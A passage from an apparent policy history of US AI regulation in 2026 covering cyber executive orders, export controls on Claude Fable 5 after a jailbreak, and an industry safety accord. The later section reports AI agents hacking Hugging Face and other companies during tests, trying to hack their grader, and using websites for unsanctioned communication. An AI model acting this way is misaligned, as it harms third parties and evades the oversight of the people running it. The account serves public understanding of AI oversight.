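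The rest of the order mostly concerns defence. Agencies had to strengthen their own networks within 30 days and help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools. The Treasury had to set up a clearinghouse where companies and officials could coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes. Prosecutors had to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers. The help for rural hospitals and community banks addresses worries similar to those Vance had expressed on his call.

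| | Biden's order, October 2023 | Trump's order, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10^26 operations in training, until Commerce chose other criteria | Chosen by the NSA's director using classified cyber tests |
| Developer's duty | Compulsory reports on training plans and test results | None; access is voluntary |
| Who tests | The developer, which reports its results | The government, if the developer agrees |
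| Dangers singled out | Weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control | Cyberattacks |

Trump's order was weaker than Biden's because nobody had to comply, but it went further by having government staff examine the models directly. Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department already had a voluntary testing programme and that the order gives no specifics on safety testing. The larger change was that the order put the NSA in charge of choosing the models and left Commerce with an advisory role.

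Reporters disagreed about how much Trump's critics had changed the order. SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026) calls it narrower than the May version, while Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026) calls the two nearly identical. Both descriptions could be fair if the drafters changed the deadline but kept the structure. A minimum of 90 days became a maximum of 30, although the 30 days are counted back from the release to trusted partners, which may come well before the public release.

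The final order set a shorter period than the draft, and the change followed a well-documented intervention by Sacks, Musk and Zuckerberg. This is good evidence that the order's opponents influenced its terms. No report shows that any of them asked for 30 days in particular, but nobody has identified a comparable change that Anthropic obtained.

Anthropic may still have influenced the clause on trusted partners. Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gives a dangerous model to selected defenders before anyone else, and the order offers other developers a way to do the same with the government's help. OpenAI was also restricting its most advanced cyber model by then, so officials had two examples. On the day Trump signed the order, Anthropic said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it was admitting about 150 more organisations after several weeks of work with the government and others.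 The drafters seem to have written down a practice that the companies had started and officials had since joined.

### Sceptics and outside tests

Sacks thought the alarm was exaggerated. He said on his podcast that people were treating Mythos as "some existential threat" and that it wouldn't be one if everyone used AI tools to improve their security. People familiar with the debate told the Journal that some officials and congressional aides feared an overreaction. Some security experts and open-source developers accepted that the model was dangerous but told Fortune that the world would be safer if every defender could use it, not just the partners Anthropic had picked.

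Britain's AI Security Institute provided the most useful outside check. It gave Mythos a simulated 32-step attack on a computer network, and the model completed all the steps in 3 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere between about 7 and 65 per cent, but even one complete run shows that the model can carry out the attack. A simulation can't show how often it would succeed against a real company whose staff noticed the attack and responded. The institute called Mythos a "step up" from earlier models and expected more like it (Boak and O'Brien, 2026, *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO*).

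Project Glasswing also gave others a chance to check the claims. By early June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, by Anthropic's count. Maintainers had already repaired the three flaws that Anthropic described in its announcement. For many of the others, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, which lets people confirm later that the company had the details on 7 April. The count doesn't show how many flaws an attacker could have used to do serious damage, and Anthropic selected the examples it described. But many of the partners are large technology companies, some of them Anthropic's competitors, and they would have noticed if the model found nothing.

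The tests support Anthropic's claim that the model was a real advance, but they don't settle Sacks's objection, which was about whether defenders would repair their systems in time. They also came too late to explain the first reactions in Washington, since Vance's call and the meeting with the banks came before the British results appeared in the press. Whatever convinced American officials at that stage came from Anthropic or from tests the government has not published.

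### What else had changed

Some of the administration's work on testing may have begun before Mythos. The office of the national cyber director was developing a framework under which the Pentagon would test AI models before federal, state and local governments used them. *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* reports that two people told Axios the framework was fairly far along, and one of them said work on it was under way before the release of Mythos. If that person is right, the government was moving towards more testing without being prompted by the public warning.

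This evidence against Anthropic's influence has two weaknesses. First, the framework covered models that governments would use, and a buyer checking a product is more ordinary than a regulator inspecting every new model. Second, the source dated the work only to before the release on 7 April. Anthropic had been briefing officials privately since about early March, so the framework could predate the announcement and still be a response to the warning. A dated earlier draft would settle the timing, but the White House hasn't released one.

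The people in charge had also changed. Sacks stepped down in late March, and Wiles and Bessent took over much of the work on AI. They told people outside the administration that they planned a larger role. Sacks left within days of the leak and the reports of private warnings, so it is hard to separate the effect of his departure from theirs. If he had stayed, the plan might never have reached a draft. But he was able to stop the signing from outside, so his departure didn't remove the opposition.

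Public opinion probably mattered less. In a Pew Research Center survey, 50 per cent of Republicans and 51 per cent of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. According to the Times, Trump's officials worried about being blamed for an AI-enabled cyberattack. But general unease about AI doesn't explain why the plan appeared in April, or why the order covers hacking but not jobs, chatbots or deepfakes.

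Anthropic had been warning about dangerous AI for years, but warnings alone had not moved the administration, and in October 2025 the White House responded by attacking the company. Six months later, it took a warning from Anthropic seriously. *Anthropic's Mythos puts DC, Wall Street on high alert* (2026), a report from The Hill carried by QOSHE, noted that this warning was received differently from earlier ones. It concerned a model that already existed and that officials could try for themselves, and the company had given up sales because of it.

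### If Anthropic had said nothing

Even without Anthropic, officials would have learned about these capabilities fairly soon. Yoshua Bengio had already observed that advanced models were finding many unknown flaws, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI*. By early May, Axios was reporting that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos. A source in a CNN report carried by Egypt Independent predicted that Google's next model would have similar skills and that Chinese open-source models would follow within a few months.

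If GPT-5.5 is the comparison, Anthropic's private warnings came about eight weeks before officials would have known anyway, and its public announcement came about four weeks before. OpenAI also consulted the administration before it previewed its cyber model, so officials would still have heard from a developer without Anthropic's warnings. If every company had kept quiet, officials would have had to wait for outsiders to test a released model, or for an attack.

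A few weeks could matter a great deal to a bank that needed to repair its software, but they matter less to whether the United States would have had an executive order on frontier models by the end of 2026. The order concerns cyberattacks because the new models were good at them, and a second company's model would have raised the same issue. Anthropic's warning probably affected when the administration acted, and its decision to withhold Mythos gave officials an example of how to share a dangerous model. There is much weaker evidence that the warning made the administration accept a rule it would otherwise have rejected.

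This estimate assumes someone in government was ready to notice. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, told Politico in June that Trump's officials had dismissed the risks, and so had not prepared and had hired none of the experts they needed, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026). Access to Mythos was also uneven. Anthropic had consulted the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect infrastructure such as banks and power plants, before the launch, but the agency still couldn't use Mythos two weeks after Bessent and Powell met the banks, according to Axios' *CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

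## The June 2026 order against Claude Fable 5

On 12 June 2026, ten days after President Trump signed an order that left government review of new models voluntary, his Commerce Department forced Anthropic to take two models offline. Anthropic thought officials had exaggerated the danger, so the simplest version of the influence account, in which officials follow the developer's warning, can't explain the decision.

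### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 went to the general public with safeguards meant to keep people from using its hacking capabilities. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went only to vetted partners in Project Glasswing. Anthropic said at the launch that it probably couldn't make any model immune to jailbreaks, which are methods of getting past such safeguards.

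Researchers at Amazon, which supplies computing to Anthropic and has invested at least $13 billion in it, found one within two days. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so that day. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) bases this account on interviews with people on various sides. At least five other companies, which have not been publicly identified, also called senior officials by the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

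Officials spent hours on 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 1 p.m., according to Axios' source at the company, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down both models because of a "national security threat" that they didn't explain. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. Anthropic had shut off both models for everyone. Lutnick had barred only foreign nationals from using them, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff, but the company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality.

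Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by 14 June. On 26 June Lutnick let a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, including foreign employees of the partners and of Anthropic (Reddie 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available again the next day.

### An export control on a named model

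Export controls normally restrict sending sensitive goods or know-how abroad. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can require a single company to get a licence for a particular export by sending it an "is informed" letter. As Lawfare explains, the letter takes effect at once, without the public consultation that a new regulation would need. Under the deemed-export rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States, such as a foreign engineer in San Francisco, counts as exporting it to that person's country.

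Lutnick relied on two legal provisions, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's analysis, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

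Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model for national security reasons. An earlier rule had covered a model's weights, the numbers produced by training, but Anthropic's customers never received the weights and instead sent requests to a model on a remote server. BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's supporters thought the agency lacked it. Lutnick also demanded a licence for every foreign person worldwide, although the military-intelligence provision concerns only certain countries.

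Lawyers disagreed about whether the order was legal. Lawfare described "at least a facially plausible legal framework", whereas Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, according to The Next Web (2026). It dropped the case after Lutnick lifted the controls, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, published by its law firm, Spencer Fane. The suit therefore produced no ruling on the new power.

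### Who had tested the claim

Lutnick's letter didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report published in Business Standard as *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. On 18 June, four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, wrote to him to ask what analysis officials had done beforehand. Duncan (2026) reported that day, in *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration’s Anthropic restrictions*, that the government had still given no official explanation.

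Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, gave a partial answer in a congressional hearing that S&P Global (2026) reported on 17 July. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation of the risks". He would neither confirm nor deny that Jassy had called. Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that was the job of CAISI, the department's testing centre. He also said that other agencies hadn't reviewed the letter and didn't need to. Kessler was defending the decision against criticism from members of Congress, and the article doesn't quote him on when CAISI tested the model or what it found.

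Digital Today, following Politico, reports that the NSA reviewed Amazon's findings before the order and that the administration judged them sufficient. If so, a government body did check the claim, but it had less than a day between Jassy's call and the 90-minute ultimatum. Reviewing a company's report is also different from testing the bypass on the model, and neither Axios nor Herrera and Nolan mention a government test of that kind before the order.

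The evidence that CAISI tested the safeguards comes from Anthropic. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published the day the controls ended, says that CAISI's researchers had tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". They must have tested the improved ones after 12 June, but Anthropic doesn't say when they tested the original ones. Anthropic's earlier *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the American government and Britain's AI Security Institute had helped to test the safeguards before the launch.

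If CAISI's staff did think that highly of the original safeguards, Lutnick's order is hard to reconcile with the work of the agency Kessler cited. But CAISI's own account could differ. Two days before the order, Mahasenan (2026) reported in *White House Restricts Public AI Safety Reports Amid Security Concerns* that the White House had told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations of advanced models. Outsiders therefore have no document to compare with Anthropic's summary of the tests and Kessler's general assurance.

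### What Anthropic disputed

Anthropic accepted that Amazon's researchers had got past a safeguard, but denied that this exposed anything dangerous. On 12 June it said the demonstration it had seen identified a few minor, already known software flaws. By 30 June it had reviewed the evidence with Amazon and the government, and added that in one case Fable 5 had also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw.

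When Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws. Every model it tested, including the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic said that it sets its safeguards to block many harmless requests as a margin of safety, and that Amazon's researchers had got only as far as this margin. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. Anthropic had given her the report. It also chose the models for the comparison, though anyone with the report could repeat the test.

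According to CyberScoop, officials also worried that if researchers in the United States could get past the safeguards, foreign adversaries could too. David Sacks, who was still advising Trump, said Amodei had called the problem minor and refused to fix it. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that officials would never have imposed the order if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access.

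Anthropic was describing what this bypass had revealed, while officials worried about what another might reveal, since the model behind the safeguards was Mythos. A failure within two days of release is some evidence that others exist. Anthropic answered that its testers had spent thousands of hours on the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of hacking skills. It added that no company could release a model if the government withdrew one over every narrow failure.

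### Did officials judge for themselves?

Some officials wanted controls before Amazon found anything. A few weeks before the order, the administration approved a list of 111 organisations that Anthropic planned to let use Mythos. Anthropic then disclosed that about 50 more had access, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. Press reports identified it as SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it to China. According to Duncan, the administration considered export controls then but held off after Anthropic cut off the Korean company's access. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the NSA was pushing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out.

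Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* points out that Jeff Bezos, Amazon's executive chairman, owns the Post, and that the Post's story made Amazon's role look less important. But WIRED's sources also said that the SK Telecom dispute came first, according to the extract in Slashdot's *The Korean Telecom Giant At the Center of Anthropic's Mythos Controversy*.

The scope of the order also supports this account. Amazon's finding concerned the safeguards on Fable 5, but Lutnick also restricted Mythos 5, which only vetted partners could use. Worry about who those partners were explains that restriction better than Amazon's finding does. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) quotes a source who said that the motive was partly suspicion that a China-linked group had used Mythos. Anthropic, however,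 said that the White House hadn't mentioned Chinese access in their talks about the bypass. Lutnick also removed the controls in two stages, which fit two separate concerns. He released Mythos 5 first, to named organisations, and Fable 5 only after Anthropic had improved its safeguards. He may still have restricted both at the start because they were the same model.

Accounts differ on what officials thought of the launch itself. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government several times and that nobody objected. Miami Herald's *The White House asks Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 days after release* relays a report that the administration had tried to stop the release and failed. Both could be true if the officials Anthropic notified were not the ones who tried to stop the release. A dated letter or email would settle the question.

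### What Amazon's warning added

Amazon's warning best explains the timing of the order. The administration had considered controls and put them aside, then imposed them about a day after Jassy spoke to Bessent. Amazon stood to lose money if Anthropic suffered, which made its warning more credible than a competitor's would have been. But Amazon also builds its own AI models, so its interests were mixed. Herrera and Nolan found it unclear whether Jassy expected export controls to follow.

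Jassy told Bessent that he was concerned about the hacking abilities of all frontier models, but officials restricted only one company's models. They can't have based that choice on his warning, so they must have had their own reasons for it.

This sequence resembles Rasmusen's model of lobbying, in which a company's claim prompts an official to check it before acting. Kessler's statement would then be compatible with the press reports, since a phone call could have prompted the evaluation that officials relied on. How far the decision was the government's own would depend on the quality of that check. On the public evidence, it was a quick review of another company's work by an agency that already favoured controls.

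### Anthropic's own warnings

Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos in April had led officials to treat models of its kind as exceptionally dangerous. An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass "the bar that Mythos set". Sacks used Anthropic's reputation for safety against it. According to Albergotti, he wrote that the company had always said safety came first but in this case had "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety".

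By June, though, officials no longer had to rely on Anthropic's account of what Mythos could do, because the British institute had tested it and the NSA had been using it since at least April. Anthropic's warnings probably influenced how officials described the threat and which company they watched most closely. The warnings explain the order itself less well, because Anthropic was by then telling the same officials that Fable 5 was safe to sell.

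Amodei had also asked for a power of this kind. In a June open letter, mentioned in HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026), he called for government to be able to block unsafe deployments. The commentary *Did Anthropic Ask for This?* compares his proposal with the order that followed two days later and argues that he got what he wanted. He had proposed blocking a model "in light of third-party assessment", and Amazon was a third party. But the NSA had begun to push for controls before he made the proposal, so the proposal can't have started that effort. Anthropic replied that it had meant a transparent process set out in law, not a private letter that gave no reasons.

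The order deprived Anthropic of its best public model for eighteen days while the company was preparing to sell shares, and OpenAI could keep selling GPT-5.5. Critics who accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture would not have predicted this. If Anthropic's warnings helped bring about the order, the company couldn't control their effect.

### The quarrel with the administration

Officials may also have acted because they disliked the company, which was still suing over the Pentagon's supply-chain designation. Sacks denied that this dispute played any part. The strongest evidence against his denial is that GPT-5.5 stayed on sale even though Axios had reported in May that it matched Mythos.

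But relations had been improving since April, and the administration soon asked OpenAI to limit a release as well. OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it released its next models, the GPT-5.6 family, only to a small group of partners. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic, by contrast, threatened civil and criminal penalties. The difference might reflect hostility, or only that OpenAI had agreed to what officials wanted and Anthropic had refused.

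The dispute over the extra 50 organisations could have affected the order even if nobody wanted revenge. It had given officials a recent reason not to believe Amodei when he told them the bypass was minor. They might have given a company they trusted the weekend to prove its case.

### The terms of the models' return

To get Fable 5 back online, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens what users ask and what the model answers. Anthropic says that in over 99 per cent of cases the classifier blocks the technique Amazon reported, but that it also leads to more refusals of harmless requests. Users soon complained about restrictions on coding and basic biology, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

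Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards. It would provide staff to work alongside the government's testers, computing power for their research, and prompt reports of serious jailbreaks. Officials should therefore be able to test the next model directly rather than rely on a report from Amazon. They will also depend more on Anthropic's staff and computing power, which risks information capture.

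Anthropic started drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft has four criteria: how far a technique takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it needs and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would score low on the first criterion, so such a scale would have favoured Anthropic's side of the argument in June.

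Lutnick wrote on X that the government had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5" (Enterprise AI World, *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). Trump's order of 2 June had created no approval process, but Kessler told Congress that companies now knew that if they didn't follow the order's voluntary procedure, BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of models. A person familiar with the matter had already told Axios that the result was "a de-facto licensing regime".

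On 3 August, five senators wrote to six senior officials to ask which agencies judge a model's risk, by what standards, and how a company can contest the decision (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). The senators accepted that the administration may have been responding to real security concerns, but they described the concern Lutnick had cited in June as "undisclosed". They gave the officials 30 days to reply.

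## The September 2026 calls to slow down and the White House Accord

Ten days after Claude Fable 5 came back online, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, and OpenAI was testing a large group of them on cybersecurity. From 11 to 13 July 2026, hundreds of them attacked systems unrelated to the test. They also tried to hack the program grading them. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, later concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the grading worked.

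Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents. At the end of July, Anthropic announced that Claude models had hacked into three companies during cybersecurity tests. It disclosed a fourth case on 9 September, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. The article also reports that OpenAI's agents had used more than ten other websites for unsanctioned communications. In the spring, the agents had turned a German website into a bulletin board for other agents, and OpenAI's officials kept this quiet for weeks after learning of it.

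The incidents could explain both the warnings and the official action of that autumn. Officials could learn of the attack on Hugging Face without a developer telling them, but they needed OpenAI and the outside investigators to explain who had done it and how. OpenAI's silence about the German website shows how much a company can still withhold from officials.

### OpenAI asks for mandatory rules

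On 9 September Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wrote that the prospect of AI speeding up its own development "demands more than voluntary commitments". He asked Congress for testing standards, independent assessments, cybersecurity requirements and mandatory reporting of serious incidents. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) also lists "pre-deployment evaluation gates", which would require a finished model to be tested before its release.

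Critics close to the White House repeated the charge that such rules protect the leading companies, according to NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models*. OpenAI's proposal is partial evidence against that charge. It would cover only the handful of companies with the most powerful models, and OpenAI said lawmakers should not use it to restrict open models, which anyone can download and adapt. A company trying to shut out cheaper competitors would have had good reason to ask for rules that covered more companies and restricted open models.

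NDTV calls the proposal a reversal, and it was at least OpenAI's second. Altman asked the Senate for AI licensing in 2023, but OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024. OpenAI said it had reconsidered because of a recent jump in capabilities, and it endorsed four Californian bills, including some it had lobbied against. Governor Newsom signed two of them, SB 813 and AB 1405, on the day of the endorsement, so OpenAI's public support came too late to help either bill through the legislature.

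OpenAI wanted Congress to act before it adjourned in December, and promised to support state bills until it did. Republicans controlled both chambers until then, but a month before the elections, *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* (Gold, 2026) reported that industry leaders were preparing for a Democratic Congress. A sceptic could see the deadline as an attempt to get a milder law while one was still available, though supporting state bills would be odd if OpenAI's main aim was to escape strict rules.

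### Amodei's essay and the other chief executives

Three days later, Dario Amodei went further, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models so that safety work can catch up. One reason he gave was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The other was the attack on Hugging Face. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

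Amodei wrote that AI self-improvement was "starting to happen", while OpenAI had written that the fully autonomous kind "is not happening today". They can both be right, because Amodei was counting AI systems that help human researchers and OpenAI was describing systems that no longer need them. To find out how far self-improvement had gone, an official would have had to ask the companies.

Amodei proposed three steps:

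1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier developer gives an outside team such as METR lasting access to its models and training, much like an employee's. The team checks whether the company keeps its safety promises, and reports incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once and asked governments to require it of other frontier companies.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress.
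3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it would be to verify compliance.

He said that pacing did not mean halting training. He thought the pause some people proposed in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how powerful models fail. He thought an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the danger.

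Much of this plan depends on governments. Amodei said some forms of coordination would be "legally challenging" without their support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rival companies. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* also quotes him arguing that laws take time and that companies should set voluntary standards in parallel. An opponent of regulation could accept voluntary standards and ignore the rest of the plan.

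Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier development and said that OpenAI would also admit embedded evaluators. Elon Musk endorsed the essay too, but he thought research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, by the newsletter writer Alberto, also lists Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as a supporter. Jensen Huang of Nvidia was the exception. He agreed with Trump that there was too much alarm and said that companies could choose to pace themselves.

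Dave Karpf, who has spent years criticising technology executives' manifestos, accepted Amodei's description of a commercial race to the bottom but not his remedy. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), he asked whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all, and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. The leading company has less to fear from a slowdown than the companies behind it, which makes it harder to explain why Altman and Musk, whose companies were trying to catch up, agreed with Amodei.

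### Trump's refusal

By mid-September, the heads of four frontier developers publicly supported slowing down in some form. Trump, who considered the danger a "hoax", refused. He answered the essay by saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto. Altman replied indirectly that Trump could win the Nobel Peace Prize, an appeal that had little to do with how dangerous the models were.

The Chinese response was also hostile. *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, described the essay as an attempt to hold back China's AI development and preserve American dominance. Even so, during Xi Jinping's state visit later that month, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Amodei (2026) applauded this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, and the hotline is a modest version of his third step. But the essay that *Global Times* criticized had appeared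 only about two weeks earlier, and governments usually spend longer than that preparing summit announcements.

Democratic governors reacted differently from Trump. The Associated Press wrote in the Los Angeles Times that they were "rushing to show they're taking the warnings seriously". They had heard the same warnings and read about the same incidents as the president, so the difference has more to do with politics than with evidence.

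### Zuckerberg's draft

Trump nevertheless signed a document about AI safety on 29 September, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. He had decided to replace the word "artificial", and he ordered the government to do the same in an executive order that day. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traces the idea for the accord to a conversation between Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House. They sat next to each other at the state dinner for Xi and talked about concerns over AI regulation (NDTV, *How State Dinner Chat Led To Big Tech's New AI Pact*, 2026).

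Zuckerberg then discussed a set of principles with Huang and sent a draft to other executives before they met Trump for lunch. According to Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, Politico confirmed the story with five people familiar with the meeting, two of whom said Huang and administration officials had helped shape the text. Meta declined to comment.

If these reports are right, the Accord is the clearest case since 2021 of a company writing a document that an American president signed. But the text came from less alarmed members of the industry. Zuckerberg and Huang had not been among the executives warning of catastrophe. Meta had fought SB 1047 and refused to sign the European code of practice, and Huang sold chips to all the competing AI developers.

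The warnings may still have created the need for an accord, since six companies would probably not have promised to audit themselves if nobody had been asking them to. But the July incidents could have created the same need without the warnings. According to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, companies must make sure that their models do not hack or gain access to technical systems in unintended ways, a requirement that news of those incidents could have prompted on its own.

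### The Accord beside the companies' proposals

The Accord has four layers of controls. Each company monitors its models, an internal team checks the monitoring, an outside auditor checks it again, and a committee of the board oversees everyone.

| | OpenAI, 9 September | Amodei, 12 September | The Accord, 29 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Testing standards and cybersecurity requirements | Enough time to align and safeguard models; common standards among companies | Monitoring during training and use for cyber, biological and chemical threats and for unintended hacking; an internal team to check it |
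| Outside auditor | Independent assessment of the most advanced models | Embedded evaluators with access like an employee's | An independent auditor or evaluator |
| Board committee | Not among the main requests | Not among the three steps | An independent committee that receives the audit reports and sees that problems get fixed |
| Pace | Tests before release; no full self-improvement until it is safe | Limits on the rate of unchecked progress | No limit |
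| Legal force | An act of Congress | A voluntary start, with governments asked to require evaluators | None, though companies may later favour a law |

The main point all three have in common is the outside auditor. But the Accord gives few details of how the audits will work, so an auditor who visited once a year and saw little might satisfy it. Amodei had wanted evaluators to be there all the time and to watch models during training. In November he wrote that the Accord "advocated similar steps", which gives it more credit than its text supports.

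The board committee has no counterpart in either company's main proposals. The four layers look much more like the way a listed company checks its accounts, with internal controls, internal auditors, an outside audit firm and an audit committee. Zuckerberg runs a listed company, so he already knew this model. It catches mistakes that managers want to find, but works less well if the managers themselves are the problem. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models began hacking outside systems. Under the Accord, companies are to "empower" the internal team, but how well this works depends heavily on whether the team could overrule a chief executive who wanted to go ahead.

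The Accord makes voluntary the measures that the companies had asked Congress to make compulsory. Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. Asked why the rules weren't tougher, he said the chief executives "love" America, according to The Free Press Journal's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*. He was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety but didn't explain how it would work. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* notes that Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon came to the lunch but did not sign, so the Accord doesn't cover two of the largest companies in the field.

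The signatories had different ideas of what came next. Amodei told reporters that the Accord was only "a start", and Zuckerberg used the same words. David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) took this to mean that Sacks considered the job done. The text allows for both views, since it includes the statement that "it may make sense to codify these steps" over time. An administration that wanted no new law could now cite the Accord instead, which is the kind of substitution that Yew and Judge warn about. But OpenAI and Anthropic didn't use it that way, and Amodei was asking for legislation again two months later.

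On 3 December, officials from the administration's AI task force met the six companies and set deadlines, according to a White House statement reported by CNA (2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce how it will implement its controls. The companies are to write the minimum standards for those controls themselves by 31 January 2027, and "will aim to" have their board committees meet by the same day to review compliance. The committees may therefore have only a month of auditing to review.

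The same statement includes a judgement that officials made themselves. Officials and the companies repeated "the government's assessment" that AI companies' recent discoveries about cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data secret, did not present "an immediate and widespread threat".

### Who chooses the auditor

Conrad Stosz, the former head of CAISI, had objected in September that the companies planned to set their own auditing terms and pick their own evaluators. He was speaking about Amodei's and Altman's plans, but his objection applies equally to the Accord. The Accord establishes no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The companies are to work out standards among themselves at regular meetings.

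Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. But the most important feature of those supervisors is that they work for the regulator, so a bank can't replace one who finds too many problems. METR or another evaluator needs a developer's permission to come in, and may want the developer to invite it back.

Stosz said that many evaluators would like to work inside the laboratories, but that it was "a little ambiguous" what embedding meant. He asked whether the companies would grant access in a way that kept evaluators independent. He leads governance work at Transluce, an evaluation organisation that has tested systems for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and chairs a forum that is drafting best practices for such work. Andrew Strait, who had recently left Britain's AI Security Institute, added that no universal standards exist for testing the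 safety of AI systems. Financial auditors, by contrast, can check a company's accounts against rules that the company didn't write.

In their responses in the Los Angeles Times, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI explained why a company should choose its own examiner. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company had called for regulation for several years. Liz Bourgeois of OpenAI pointed out that the company had recently paused training of its most advanced models, and said that safe development "starts with what companies like ours do ourselves".

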